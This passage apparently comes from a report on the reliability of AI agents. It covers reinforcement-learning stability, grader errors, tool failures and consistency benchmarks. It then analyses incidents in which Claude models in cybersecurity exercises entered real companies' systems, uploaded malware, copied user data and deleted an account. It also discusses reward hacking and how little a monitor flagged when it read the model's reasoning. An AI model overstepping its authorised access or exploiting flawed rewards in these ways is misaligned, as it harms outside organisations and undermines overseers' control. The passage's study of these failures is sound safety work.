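GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so the attempts must vary. *Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. If entropy falls too early, the eight attempts become nearly identical, their advantages approach zero, and learning stalls. In the trip-planning study, this happened with 500 training requests but not with 1,000, for the same number of updates.

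To preserve variety, Wu and colleagues kept the imitation stage short and loosened GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, updates stop pushing up a token that started at 1% once it passes 1.2% in that round, so a rare but useful choice spreads slowly. Training can also fail from too much variety, as in the LongCat-Next collapses, where entropy shot up and the output became increasingly random.

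Rewards can also be too rare. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on hard requests scored 25.9% on the trip-planning test, while one trained on a mixture scored 49.9%. The model trained on hard requests still scored about twice the 12.2% it had before reinforcement learning, although Wu and colleagues call its result a collapse.

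Wrong grades do different amounts of damage depending on their pattern. Suppose a grader reverses its verdict at random in a share e of attempts. An agent with success rate p then earns an average reward of

e + (1 − 2e)p.

When the grader's error rate e is 10%, the gap between a good and a bad policy shrinks by a fifth, which slows learning without reversing it. A grader that an agent can reliably exploit is more dangerous, because training then reinforces the exploit. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

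### Tool failures in 0% to 10% of calls

Real software tools time out and return errors. Wu and colleagues tested how this affects training by making each tool call fail with a fixed probability between 0% and 10%. A failed call returned a message that the tool was unavailable. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model at each failure rate, with the same reward and settings, and then tested each trained model with tools that always worked.

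The final success rate changed little at failure rates up to 5%. At 10%, training was slower and more erratic, and the trained agent did clearly worse on every measure. With nine calls per attempt, a 5% failure rate disrupts about 37% of attempts and a 10% rate about 61%. Wu and colleagues suggest that at the higher rate, too few attempts succeed to give the agent enough useful rewards.

The limit between 5% and 10% is unlikely to hold in every setting. Even at a 5% failure rate, an agent that makes 50 calls per task would meet at least one failure in 92% of attempts. The failures were independent and clearly labelled, so a second call would usually work. A tool that returns a plausible but wrong price would be harder to learn from.

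Rabanser and colleagues injected faults during testing with 20% probability, and most of the large commercial models they studied lost little accuracy. An agent can therefore cope well with tools that break during use, even though broken tools during training might have made it worse.

### Repeating and rewording a task

An average success rate of 90% can describe two very different agents. One has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so it succeeds five times in a row on only 59% of tasks. The other always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so users can learn which tasks to avoid. Researchers write *pass^k* for success on all k attempts and *pass@k* for success on at least one.

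Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap between the two for all 15 models. They turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it, so much of the remaining variation comes from rounding and from how the servers group requests. The same numerical effects make the two engines produce different results in training.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes updated scores from this study, averaged over two benchmarks: GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk. The four most accurate agents solve 75–80% of tasks and score between 0.81 and 0.87 for consistent outcomes. The least accurate agent solves 17% but scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. Most of the others score between 0.55 and 0.73.

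According to the tracker, reliability lags behind accuracy. That is a fair summary for GAIA, where two models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no more reliable than their predecessors. But across both benchmarks, the most accurate agents are also among the most consistent, partly because the results of an agent that solves nearly everything can't vary much. Consistency also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

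Rewording a request lowers an agent's accuracy more than a tool fault does. The tracker divides an agent's accuracy on reworded requests by its accuracy on the originals, and the ratios range from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the highest overall reliability scores 1.00 for tool faults but only 0.84 for rewording. A customer who writes "end my plan" may get a different result from the same agent than one who writes "cancel my subscription."

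These τ-bench scores are based on only 26 tasks, because the researchers removed the tasks with errors. They also found that agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in copies online, and blocked the copies they knew of before publishing the new results.

### Long tasks

Rabanser and colleagues found that as tasks got harder across GAIA's three difficulty levels, outcomes became steadily more consistent for some models and less consistent for others. For most models, the amount of computing an agent used became less predictable on harder tasks. However, difficulty is only a rough stand-in for length, and the study did not measure how behaviour changes within a single long run.

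An instruction can lose much of its effect after a few steps, even though it is still in the text that the model reads. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a run of almost 1,900 actions by the company's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed parts of the run and inserted a reminder to stay within the assigned task. The model stopped its out-of-bounds activity in 90% of replays when the reminder came directly before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

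### Agents that entered real systems

The run came from one of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic ran before releasing models. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and entered a real company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name, then copied the company's user data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into a system outside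 the exercise.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Most of those runs probably had neither internet access nor instructions to attack anything, so the search does not imply a rate of four in 481 million. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes a similar case at OpenAI, which had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models broke out of a test environment.

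### Instability, changed conditions or a fault of goals?

#### The case for instability

An agent's earlier conclusions are part of the text it reads next, so a wrong conclusion can reinforce itself. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world harm in about 88% of its answers to test questions, but this share fell to about 15% within about 200 actions. Separate copies of the model, shown each tool output on its own, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model reached the same judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The fading effect of the reminders also fits this explanation.

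None of the agents behaved erratically or drifted from the assigned task. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in all four runs of its exercise, so it would have scored highly on a test of behavioural consistency. Any instability was in the agents' judgement of where they were.

#### The case for changed conditions

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one had usually been right. The models were also told during the exercise that they were in a simulation. When Anthropic stated unambiguously that a system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. When the research model had a permitted way to give up, it always did so soon after its target disappeared. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

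It has since withdrawn that description, for good reason. At one decision point, weaker signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 noted that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and assumed it had permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

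#### The case for a fault of goals

On this reading, training taught the models to value finishing a task too highly compared with avoiding harm. The best evidence is that models behave differently under similar conditions. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may overstate the danger, because the tests were designed to provoke such behaviour and some models correctly said that their surroundings were simulated.

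Training also made a difference. In Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. A version trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In another simulation, a model deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while no released model did.

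Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide evidence, so "recklessness" describes the fault better than "a hidden goal" does. The company could not identify a single root cause, and the possible explanations are compatible. The open connection explains how the agents reached real systems, and the feedback from their own text helps explain why they persisted. Neither explains why Mythos 5 went ahead after noting that the systems might be real. In that case, a fault in the model's goals is the strongest explanation. Opus 4.7 mostly held back once a notice denied it permission, so a mistaken assumption about the exercise better explains its behavior.

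The readings also imply different remedies. Isolated test environments address the conditions and better training addresses the goals, while a safety filter can block an action whatever its cause. Anthropic calculated that an existing filter for its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A separate monitor that also read the model's reasoning flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, in which the model repeatedly insisted that everything was simulated, the monitor flagged about half.
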